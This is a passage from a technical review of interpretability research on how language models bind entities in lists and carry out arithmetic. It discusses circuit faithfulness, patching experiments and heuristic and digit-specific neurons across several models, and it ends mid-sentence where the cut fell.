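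Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a circuit of 72 attention heads for lists of seven boxes in Llama-7B. It works in four steps:

1. Heads at the queried box's label in the list collect information about its pair.
2. Heads at the same label in the question work out where that pair comes in the list.
3. Heads at the last word of the prompt pass this position on.
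4. Other heads at the last word use the position to attend to the right object and copy it.

To test the role of position, Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of the heads in steps 2 and 3 from a prompt about the third box and inserted them into a second prompt, which had different objects and labels and a question about another box. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list.

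The circuit and the full model each answered 66% of the prompts correctly, so the circuit's faithfulness, measured here as the ratio of the two accuracies, is 1.00. But only about 70% of the heads in steps 2 and 3 carried position information, so the circuit may also contain parts of another mechanism.

### Three ways to find the key

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that models combine three mechanisms. The table applies each one to the example.

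| Mechanism | What the model carries to the last word | How this leads to "key" |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The queried box is in the first pair | Fetch the object in the first pair |
| Lexical | The queried box is D | Fetch the object bound to D |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "key" | Follow the pointer to "key" in the list |

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a token can only receive information from earlier tokens. A lexical lookup would need "key" to carry information about its box, but "key" comes before "D" in the list. A pointer to "key" can instead travel forward, first to "D" in the list, then to "D" in the question, and finally to the last word. If the question were "Which box is the key in?", the lexical mechanism would work, because the answer comes after "key" in the list.

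All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired prompts so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer after patching. In one pair, the first prompt puts the bottle in box C, the pen in A, the ball in Q and the rock in N, and the question is which box holds the rock. The second puts the bottle in Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and the question is which box holds the pen. For the patch, they took the residual-stream vector at the last word of the second prompt and inserted it at the last word of the first.

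| Answer after patching | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Q | Positional: the second prompt asked about the third pair, and the third box in the original list is Q |
| A | Lexical: the second prompt asked about the pen, which is in A in the original list |
| C | Reflexive: the second prompt's answer was C, and the pointer leads to C in the original list |
| N | The patch had no effect |

The patch has to come from a layer where the model has gathered the information for the lookup but has not yet fetched the answer. Otherwise "C" might be an answer the model had already fetched for the second prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by giving the second prompt an answer that was missing from the original list. Patching at the chosen layer no longer produced that answer, while patching one layer later did. So the vector at the chosen layer contains a pointer that only works if its target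 is in the list.

### How the mix changes

In lists of 20 items, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2 2B. The other answers mostly followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism or were items close to the patched position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

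That 20% comes from prompts that put the mechanisms in conflict. In prompts where position agreed with whichever other mechanism was the main supplement, the model consistently chose the item both pointed to. Position therefore still helps in the middle of the list, but it's too imprecise to pick out the right item alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied the list length from 3 to 20 in two models. The positional mechanism stayed effective at both ends of the list but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. Because longer lists also make longer prompts, the researchers padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of a 20-item list. The pattern hardly changed, which suggests that the number of items matters more than the number of words. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, almost no positional information was left for the first half of the list, except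 for the first item, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

Rewording the pairs made no clear difference. The three mechanisms contributed much as before when each pair used one of 12 phrasings at random, such as "was left in" or "ended up in". Adding worked examples to the prompt may matter more. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected the scores of objects in other boxes, depending on their position. This positional effect mostly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

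The mix also depends on the model's architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 models with lists of 20 items. Of the three mechanisms, the positional one had the largest share in all 13 models that encode token positions the same way in every layer, while the lexical or reflexive one did in all nine that vary the encoding between layers, including Gemma 3 and 4. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. Training data can also change the mix. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that, with up to eight objects, models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched content.

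### Predicting the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each item *i* in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to after patching. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so nearby items also gain some score, and its width σ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. Each of the other terms adds to the score of a single item. For 20 items, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to 5,600 probability distributions from Gemma-2 2B, each averaged over about 150 patched runs, and tested the fit on other distributions.

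The table shows how closely several versions matched the model, averaged over questions about the first, second and third member of each group. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

| Version | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position pointing to exactly one item | 0.85 |
| Position only, with the bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
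| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Position only, pointing to exactly one item | 0.44 |

The newer account scores 0.95, against 0.44 for the older one, which uses exact position. Making position imprecise accounts for much of the gap, raising the score to 0.76 on its own, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for the rest. Exact position does worse than assigning every item equal probability because it puts all the probability on one item, which the measure penalises heavily when the model's answers are spread out.

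The weights also depend on the direction of the question, as expected. When the answer comes first in its group, as "key" does, removing the reflexive term lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowers it only to 0.94.

These scores are for average distributions, which are easier to predict than single answers. A broad average could come from a model that is unsure on every prompt or from one that confidently picks different neighbours on different prompts. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) looked at errors on individual trials. In all seven models, an item's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, but the wrong answers were no more likely than chance to be neighbours of the right one. Imprecise position alone can't easily explain this, although the study did not test the full combination of three mechanisms.

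### Circuits for the first and the eighth box

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole vector at the last word, so their results don't show how many heads or edges each mechanism needs. The 136-pair transfer test does compare circuits, and 101 of its pairs involve entity binding. Of these, 98 compare either lists of different lengths, from two to eight boxes, or questions about different boxes in a list of eight. Most of the 101 pairs transfer in only one direction (39 of 50 in Qwen2.5-7B and 31 of 51 in Llama-3.1-8B).

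The table shows the faithfulness of Qwen's circuits for the first and eighth boxes when the question is about each of the eight boxes. Every circuit has 5% of the edges.

| Queried box | First-box circuit | Eighth-box circuit | Queried box's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
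| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In their main text, Rai and colleagues report that the first-box circuit's score falls from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27 on the eighth box. Their full results give 0.80 for the circuit on its own prompts, and 0.93 is the eighth-box circuit's score on the eighth box. The first-box circuit still scores 0.66 lower than the eighth-box circuit on the eighth box.

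The circuits' edges change more evenly. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, at least as high as the 0.58 overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data. The overlap falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the circuits for the first and eighth boxes.

The circuits for the first and eighth boxes are the least alike, which doesn't match the three-mechanism account in any simple way. If position dominates at both ends of the list, one might expect these two circuits to resemble each other and differ from those for the middle boxes. The model may recognise "first" and "last" through different edges, even if both count as positional information, but neither study tested this.

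The edge scores also leave out the edges that the model uses to store the pairs. Rai and colleagues corrupt each prompt by changing only the box label in the question, so the list stays the same. Since tokens only receive information from earlier ones, the model's activity while it reads the list is identical in the clean and corrupted prompts. The test would therefore miss any growth in the storage edges as the list gets longer.

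Only three entity-binding pairs fail in both directions, and two of them are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they seem. The strongest pair is in Llama, where the circuits for the first and eighth boxes fall 39 and 18 points short on each other's prompts, well above the noise floor of 12. The other two pairs are in Qwen, and both involve the eighth-box circuit. It falls only 5.9 points short on the fourth box, where the noise floor is 5.3. Its score of 0.96 on the third box counts as a failure because the native circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to a perfect match.

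### What short lists leave out

In a list of two pairs, every item is either first or last, so the positional mechanism is reliable for all of them. A researcher who tested only such lists could measure high faithfulness and correctly find that position was enough for them, but would have no sign that the mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

Accuracy might not reveal a drop in faithfulness either. In tests by Rai and colleagues, Qwen answered 68% of the two-box prompts correctly, 80% with three boxes and 98% with five. Longer lists contain more possible wrong answers, but they also repeat the pattern more often, which may help the model infer the task. Yet the faithfulness of Qwen's two-box circuit fell from 1.11 on two boxes to 0.82 on three and 0.68 on four. It then stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 for five to eight boxes, so most of the drop came with the third and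 fourth boxes.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms already exist in the model, and they matter more as the list grows. They may be active even on short lists, where they make little difference because position is precise enough. A circuit found on short lists could then leave them out, or include them without anyone noticing, which may have happened with the 72 heads in Llama-7B.

### Gradual change or a switch

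The patching results suggest that the change is gradual. The positional signal in the middle of the list weakens as items are added, and the combined formula adds all three contributions on every prompt, with no rule for choosing one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used a simple classifier to read an item's position from the model's internal vectors. It easily identified the first and last items but increasingly confused those in the middle as the list grew.

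Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers a geometric explanation. When the model processes a question about a list of facts, its internal state moves to a location that depends on the relevant fact's position in the list. The first fact's location is well separated from the others, while the later ones are close together. Zhou averaged the change in state between questions about different facts. Adding this average to the state for a new list of four facts made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact 84% of the time, compared with 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

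If two locations are a distance *d* apart and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the chance of landing closer to the wrong one is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a distance of 4σ the chance is about 2%, and at 2σ it is about 16%. Errors would therefore become more common as the locations crowd together, without any change in how the model finds the answer.

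The scores of Qwen's first-box circuit change more abruptly, declining slightly from 0.80 to 0.68 by the seventh box and then falling to 0.27 on the eighth. Llama's first-box circuit drops less sharply, from 0.76 on the seventh box to 0.52 on the eighth. But the steady decline in overlap suggests that the fixed circuit size could explain at least part of Qwen's drop. If an important edge gradually slips down the ranking, the circuit keeps it until it falls out of the top 5%, then loses its whole contribution at once. Testing slightly larger first-box circuits on the eighth box would show how much of the drop comes from this cut-off.

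## Arithmetic written as symbols, words and code

In the entity-binding experiments, researchers lengthened the list but kept the wording almost the same. With arithmetic, they can instead change how a problem is written without changing the calculation. For example, "44 + 22 =", "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" and a line of Python can all express the same sum.

### A circuit for four-token problems

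Much of the later work starts from a circuit that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Their prompts have four tokens: a number, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. They focused on Llama-3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so must produce the full answer in one step. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 100 to test it, all of which the model answers correctly.

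They first patched each attention head and MLP block with its activity on an unrelated problem. Six of the model's 1,024 heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 are enough for multiplication. Three of these heads serve all four operators. One copies the operator to the last position, one copies the first number and one copies the second. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then work out the answer at that position. The circuit's average faithfulness is 0.96.

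This circuit contains whole MLP blocks, so Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons. In each of the last 16 layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) are enough to keep faithfulness high. They found a separate set for each operator and report that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it. But the average Jaccard overlap between two operators' sets is 0.54, so two sets of equal size would share about 70% of their neurons. The 45% figure seems to be the percentage of all neurons in the two sets combined that appear in only one of them.

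The faithfulness formula divides the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. This ratio is 1 whenever the right answer ranks first, by any margin, so it can't show whether a circuit favours the answer too strongly. A circuit can also score well while giving a wrong number a slightly higher logit than the right one.

### How the neurons add up to an answer

Since each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, the neurons' combined direct effect on the logit of an answer *r* is roughly

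$$\sum_n h_n\,(v_n \cdot u_r),$$

where $h_n$ is the activity of neuron *n*, $v_n$ is its vector and $u_r$ is the direction that the model reads as "the answer is *r*".

Nikankin and colleagues found that most of the important neurons follow simple rules about numbers. A range neuron is active when a number or the answer lies in a certain interval, a modulo neuron when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, and a pattern neuron when it has certain digits in certain places. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The table adds two invented but typical neurons: a pattern neuron for answers ending in 8 and a modulo neuron for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

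| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Neurons in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 161 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

No single neuron identifies 158, but together they support it more than any other answer. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute with different strengths. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even, and mostly pass this information to later neurons.

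Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a rule when the problems that activate it most matched the problems the rule covers by at least 60%. By this test, 91% of the important neurons follow at least one rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. If several rules support each answer, that would explain why accuracy did not fall further.

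Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm for arithmetic or a memorised list of answers. The heuristics are imperfect even on these prompts, and their flaws show more on harder problems. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to comparing quantities and cautions that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

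### The same neurons in three formats

The heuristic neurons might be specific to arithmetic written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* with symbolic problems, word problems and Python code. They used three Llama-3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In every format, the answer is a single token at the end of the prompt.

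For each format and operator, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, first with a gradient estimate and then with exact patching of the best candidates. They took the top *k* neurons in each layer and kept those on all three formats' lists. The overlap between the lists peaks at a *k* of about 50 to 100 and then declines, so the formats share more of their most important neurons than of their lower-ranked ones.

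Naganna and colleagues then ablated all the other neurons in the later layers of the 8B model. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons brought faithfulness close to the full model's level at a *k* of roughly 100 to 500. Multiplication and division improved more gradually. Conversely, ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while ablating equally many random neurons did little harm. (Since *k* is the length of each format's list, the number of shared neurons is smaller. The shared set for addition whose roles they examined has 784 neurons, or about 49 per layer.)

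They also tried to repair errors, using pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. The main results are for problems that the model got wrong as symbols but right as code or as a word problem. Copying repaired more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors at a *k* of about 50, and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. For division, it repaired about 90% when the source was a word problem, but the results were less consistent when the source was code. Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing.

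Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats mostly use the same circuit and that errors arise when its neurons are in the wrong state. The repairs only partly support this conclusion. The successful run has the same numbers and therefore the same answer, and many of the copied neurons directly promote that answer, so copying them may simply supply it. The repairs show that the model can use activity from another format when it processes a symbolic prompt, but they don't show what caused the error. The same repair would also work if the model had misread one of the numbers in an earlier layer.

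The shared neurons don't always follow the same rules in each format either. A neuron can have several labels, such as "answer range" and "answer pattern". In the 8B model, an average of 30.6% of shared neurons have exactly the same labels in all three formats. The table compares this with the percentage expected if the labels were shuffled among the neurons, and gives the average Jaccard overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats.

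| Operator | Identical labels | Expected by chance | Overlap of labels | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Agreement between formats is far above chance, but for every operation except addition, at least three quarters of the neurons gain or lose a label when the format changes. Agreement is lower in the smaller models, where exact matches average 23.1% for the 3B model and 16.7% for the 1B model. Some of the label changes may come from the 60% cut-off, since a neuron that matches a rule at 61% in one format and 59% in another would lose that label.

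The ablation tests also leave all the attention heads and the first half of the 8B model intact, and Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons only at the last token. Their results therefore concern the calculation after information about the numbers has reached that token, and the model could still read the problem differently across formats.

### A route that fails on stories and code

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how the numbers reach the last token. They looked for the least communication between positions that still lets Llama-3-8B add three numbers. The result is a subgraph with three stages, which they call All-for-One because all the problem-specific calculation happens at one token:

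1. In layers 0 to 14, no position receives information about the numbers elsewhere in the prompt. To enforce this, Mamidanna and colleagues replace the vector at each position with its average over prompts that have the same token there but different numbers in other places. A position keeps its own number and its knowledge of the general layout.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every position. The others can attend only to themselves and to a special token at the start of the prompt.
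3. In the remaining layers, the last token is under the same restriction and has to finish the calculation alone.

Nikankin and colleagues had already found two of the heads that carry numbers in layers 15 and 16. A third head carries the third number in longer sums, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists two backup heads for it.

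Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the subgraph on other ways of asking for the sum or difference of two numbers. Here, faithfulness is the share of the full model's correct answers that the subgraph also gets right.

| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as "A + B =" | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
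| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| A story about cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python code that prints a + b | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The full model solves at least 99% of the problems in every format except the symbolic one, so the last two rows reflect a failure of the subgraph. Writing the request in words makes no difference if the sentence names the operation and the numbers directly. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that stories and code require extra components to process the text.

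There may be a narrower explanation. If the averages for each format came from prompts with the same wording, as in the original experiment, the first stage preserves most of the model's information about the story but removes all information about the numbers from the words that follow them. In the code, "a" and "b" receive their values first and appear again inside the print command. The model may copy each value to the second mention of its variable before passing it to the last token, and the subgraph blocks that route. In the story, "cookies" could similarly hold the number before it.

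Naganna and colleagues limit which late neurons can contribute but not the routes information can take, while Mamidanna and colleagues limit the routes and leave the late neurons alone. Both results would fit a model in which the formats share a calculation but each format has its own route to it. A circuit for all the formats would then grow by adding routes for reading the input, while the calculation neurons stayed largely the same. Neither study measured how many edges such a route needs, so we don't know how much the circuit would grow.

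Work on word problems also separates choosing an operation from carrying it out. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) finds that the model chooses the operation in layers 13 and 14, brings in the numbers in layers 15 and 16, and calculates the answer in layer 18. In one experiment, the researchers copied the model's internal state from a problem with letters in place of numbers into an ordinary addition problem. Around layer 15, the prediction switched to the result of applying the copied operation to the addition problem's numbers. A representation of the operation can therefore work in a differently written problem, even if the model needs different components to form it.

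### Numerals and number words

In the formats of Naganna and colleagues, the model always answers in numerals. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) also varies the form of the answer. In one task the correct answer to "2 * 1 + 3" is "5", and in another the correct answer to "two times one plus three" is "five". In a third task, used as a control, the model only has to spell out an expression given in numerals, without calculating it.

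They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 2.5% of the edges in five models. The table shows faithfulness on the two calculation tasks.

| Model | Numeral circuit on numerals | Word circuit on numerals | Spelling circuit on numerals | Word circuit on words | Numeral circuit on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
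| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In Llama and the Qwen models, using the other format's circuit lowers the score by at most 7 percentage points. In Gemma, however, the number-word circuit scores barely higher on numerals than the spelling circuit does. On the spelling task, the calculation circuits score 0.12 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 or more for the spelling circuit. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends mainly on the ability required and much less on the form of the input.

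Even on their own prompts, though, the circuits in the table retain at most 61% of the model's preference, so the comparison doesn't show whether the missing part is also shared. On numerals, the spelling circuit recovers 61% to 85% of what the numeral circuit does, which is a lot for a circuit from a task without calculation. Kisako and colleagues think the spelling circuit contains edges that spelling doesn't need. When they used the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuit did worse on the other tasks.

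Another limitation is that the circuit search used only the first token of the answer. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so for an answer of 27 the circuit only has to favour "2", or "twenty" when the answer is in words. These circuits could therefore give the same rough size for the answer without sharing the way the model finds the last digit.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing between numerals and number words. They compared the top 1% of MLP neurons at the last token in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Unlike Naganna and colleagues, they included problems that the models get wrong, and measured which neurons support the model's own answer, right or wrong.

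| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the neurons are the same, though this is still far more than chance would produce (an overlap of about 0.005). The output format could explain part of the difference from the results of Naganna and colleagues. Each prompt of de Varda and colleagues includes a worked example in the same format, so when a problem is written in number words, the model should answer in number words too. A late neuron that promotes "66" does little to directly produce "sixty-six". Failed problems probably lower the overlap too, because the model may not be doing arithmetic on them at all.

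Models with more overlap between their circuits for numerals and English words tend to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models. The correlation is 0.58 for Spanish and isn't statistically significant for Italian. These correlations can't show that sharing neurons improves performance, since a model that often fails at arithmetic written in words would also have a less accurate estimate of its word circuit.

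Results for individual problems are stronger evidence. De Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the numeral neurons on each problem written in words. The model almost never answered correctly when the total was low, and did better but still often failed when it was high. Patching gave similar results. Copying the numeral neurons' activity from a problem into a version with its plus and minus signs swapped had more effect on problems that the model solves. This fits the idea that the model has a common set of calculation neurons but can't always activate them when a problem is in an unfamiliar format.

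### Addition in ordinary text

The formats so far all make it clear that the task is arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that parts of an addition circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active in text that contains no explicit sum. They studied the model using features, which are units of a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and is often easier to interpret than a neuron.

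For 36 + 59, the features form two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out its last digit. The second path includes a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this feature leads to features for answers that end in 5. Like the heuristic neurons, each path supports many numbers, and the right answer, 95, is the one that both support.

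The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements. In one table, a measurement starts at minute 6 and previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45. The feature is also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Four other features from the simple addition problems are active in this citation, as are features for when the journal began.

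To test whether the model uses the feature here, Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if this path determines the last digit. This is strong evidence that the model reuses the feature in one citation, but it doesn't establish how often the model uses the same features on ordinary text. They chose their examples from successful cases, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

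Before the model can use any of these features, it has to detect that addition is needed and find the right numbers, one of which (1959) doesn't appear in the citation. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this for journals, star tables and cost estimates. If each kind of text needs its own way of setting up the sum, this step could account for most of the growth in a general addition circuit.

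## Arithmetic with more digits and more operands

Adding a third number or a carry changes the calculation itself, while writing a sum in words or code mostly changes how the model parses it. A model that solves the harder sum might use extra mechanisms, or it might apply the same mechanism more times. If it gets the sum wrong, its usual mechanism may never have handled such cases reliably.

Edge counts can't fully separate these explanations. Extra mechanisms need extra components and a failing mechanism doesn't, but repeating a mechanism within one pass would also raise the edge count. A transformer runs each layer only once per token, so the repetition needs other components in later layers. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can reuse the same components for each step.

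### Two numbers or three

Rai and colleagues made sums slightly harder for Llama-3.1-8B by adding a third number, for example changing "10 + 50 =" to "10 + 30 + 20 =". They kept the answer the same where possible. The model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.2% on two-number sums to 96.8% on three-number sums.

Arithmetic supplies five of the 136 pairs in their transfer test. One compares two numbers with three, one compares symbols with words, and three compare different phrasings. Three of the five pairs transfer in both directions and two in one direction, with shortfalls of only about 3 percentage points at most. For the pair with different numbers of operands, the result depends on the attribution method:

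| Method | Circuit | Faithfulness on two numbers | Faithfulness on three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Two-number | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| EAP-IG | Three-number | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| EAP | Two-number | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| EAP | Three-number | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The official count uses EAP-IG, under which the two circuits are interchangeable. With EAP, the three-number circuit works on both kinds of sum, but the two-number circuit falls 8 points short on three-number sums. Rai and colleagues show the same one-way pattern for circuits from their clustering method, which uses fewer prompts to find each circuit.

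The one-way pattern seems to arise because adding three numbers takes everything the model uses to add two, plus a way to bring in the third. The extra parts do no harm on a two-number sum, but the two-number circuit lacks what a three-number sum needs. Earlier work on Llama-3-8B found an attention head that carries the third number.

However, both circuits contain 5% of the model's edges, so neither can be larger. Their Jaccard overlap under EAP-IG is 0.36, so each shares about 53% of its edges with the other. If circuits that differ this much are interchangeable, many of their edges are probably unnecessary, and the two-number circuit may have been large enough to include the third number's route. Comparing the smallest faithful circuit for each kind of sum would show more clearly whether the third number requires extra parts.

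### Separate neurons for each digit

Longer numbers could enlarge a circuit if the model handles each digit separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to the units, tens and hundreds digits. They focused mainly on Llama-3-8B, which has to produce all three digits of an answer at once.

They used 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries. For each neuron and digit position, they calculated a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activity reliably distinguishes pairs of digits in that position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both add 7 and 1 in the units, so a units neuron should respond similarly to both. Neurons scoring above a chosen threshold formed the group for that position.

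To test the groups, Baeumel and colleagues copied one group's activity from one sum into another. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. Copying in the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit, giving 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed exactly as predicted, at the threshold that worked best for each group.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
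|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results are good evidence that the groups affect particular digits, but the groups don't separate the digits perfectly. Copying the units group in Llama-3-8B lowered the original answer's probability by 79 percentage points but raised the predicted answer's probability by only 31. About 11 points went to the answer in which the tens digit changed too, and about 30 went to answers that don't combine the digits of the two results.

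Together, the groups also contain a large share of the MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B, on average about 60% per layer. Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% per layer in the later half of the model. Part of the difference comes from the selection method, because the Fisher score finds neurons whose activations vary with the digits, whether or not those neurons contribute to the answer.

The digit groups may overlap with the heuristic neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for results between 900 and 999 in the hundreds group, and these are the three-digit results that start with 9. They also found a neuron for even results in the units group, which fits because whether a number is even depends only on its last digit.

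If each digit position has its own group of neurons, a longer answer might require another group for each additional digit. But Llama-3 splits longer numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so it might reuse the same three groups for each token. The experiments used only three-digit numbers, so they don't show which is true.

The groups depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and when it predicts the first digit of a three-digit answer, the hundreds group covers 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer after the numbers reach the last token. The tens group is large in only four layers, and there is no units group.

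### Finding the carry

Digits aren't fully independent once a sum has carries, so Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units group passes a carry to the tens. They copied the group's activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. Passing the carry should have changed the result to 582, but the model's output shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. A similar test with a carry from the tens to the hundreds gave the same pattern.

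This suggests that the carry isn't passed on through the activity of the digit group where it starts. Other neurons may calculate it separately, or the tens neurons may use the original units digits directly. Because Baeumel and colleagues selected the groups on sums without carries, their method could not find neurons that respond only to a carry. Adding carries to the discovery prompts could therefore enlarge the circuit, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

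*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) provides evidence that models represent carries. A simple classifier could read the carries at every position of three-digit sums from the model's internal state. The classifier's accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was almost perfect by layer 19. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer.

Mueller and colleagues tried to locate the carry by patching Llama's internal state on two-digit sums. They found an apparent carry signal at the last token in the middle layers. But in their prompts, the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer, so they concluded that they had probably found the tens digit instead.

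### Looking one digit ahead

Models write numbers from left to right, so the first digit of a sum must account for any carry from digits that haven't been written yet. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one digit ahead.

Let $t_i$ be the sum of the digits at position *i*, counting the units as position 0, and let $c_i$ be the carry into that position. The exact rule is

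$$c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

The carry into the hundreds depends on the tens digits and on the carry from the units. Under the proposed heuristic, the model ignores the actual carry from the units and considers only its smallest and largest possible values. Its estimate is

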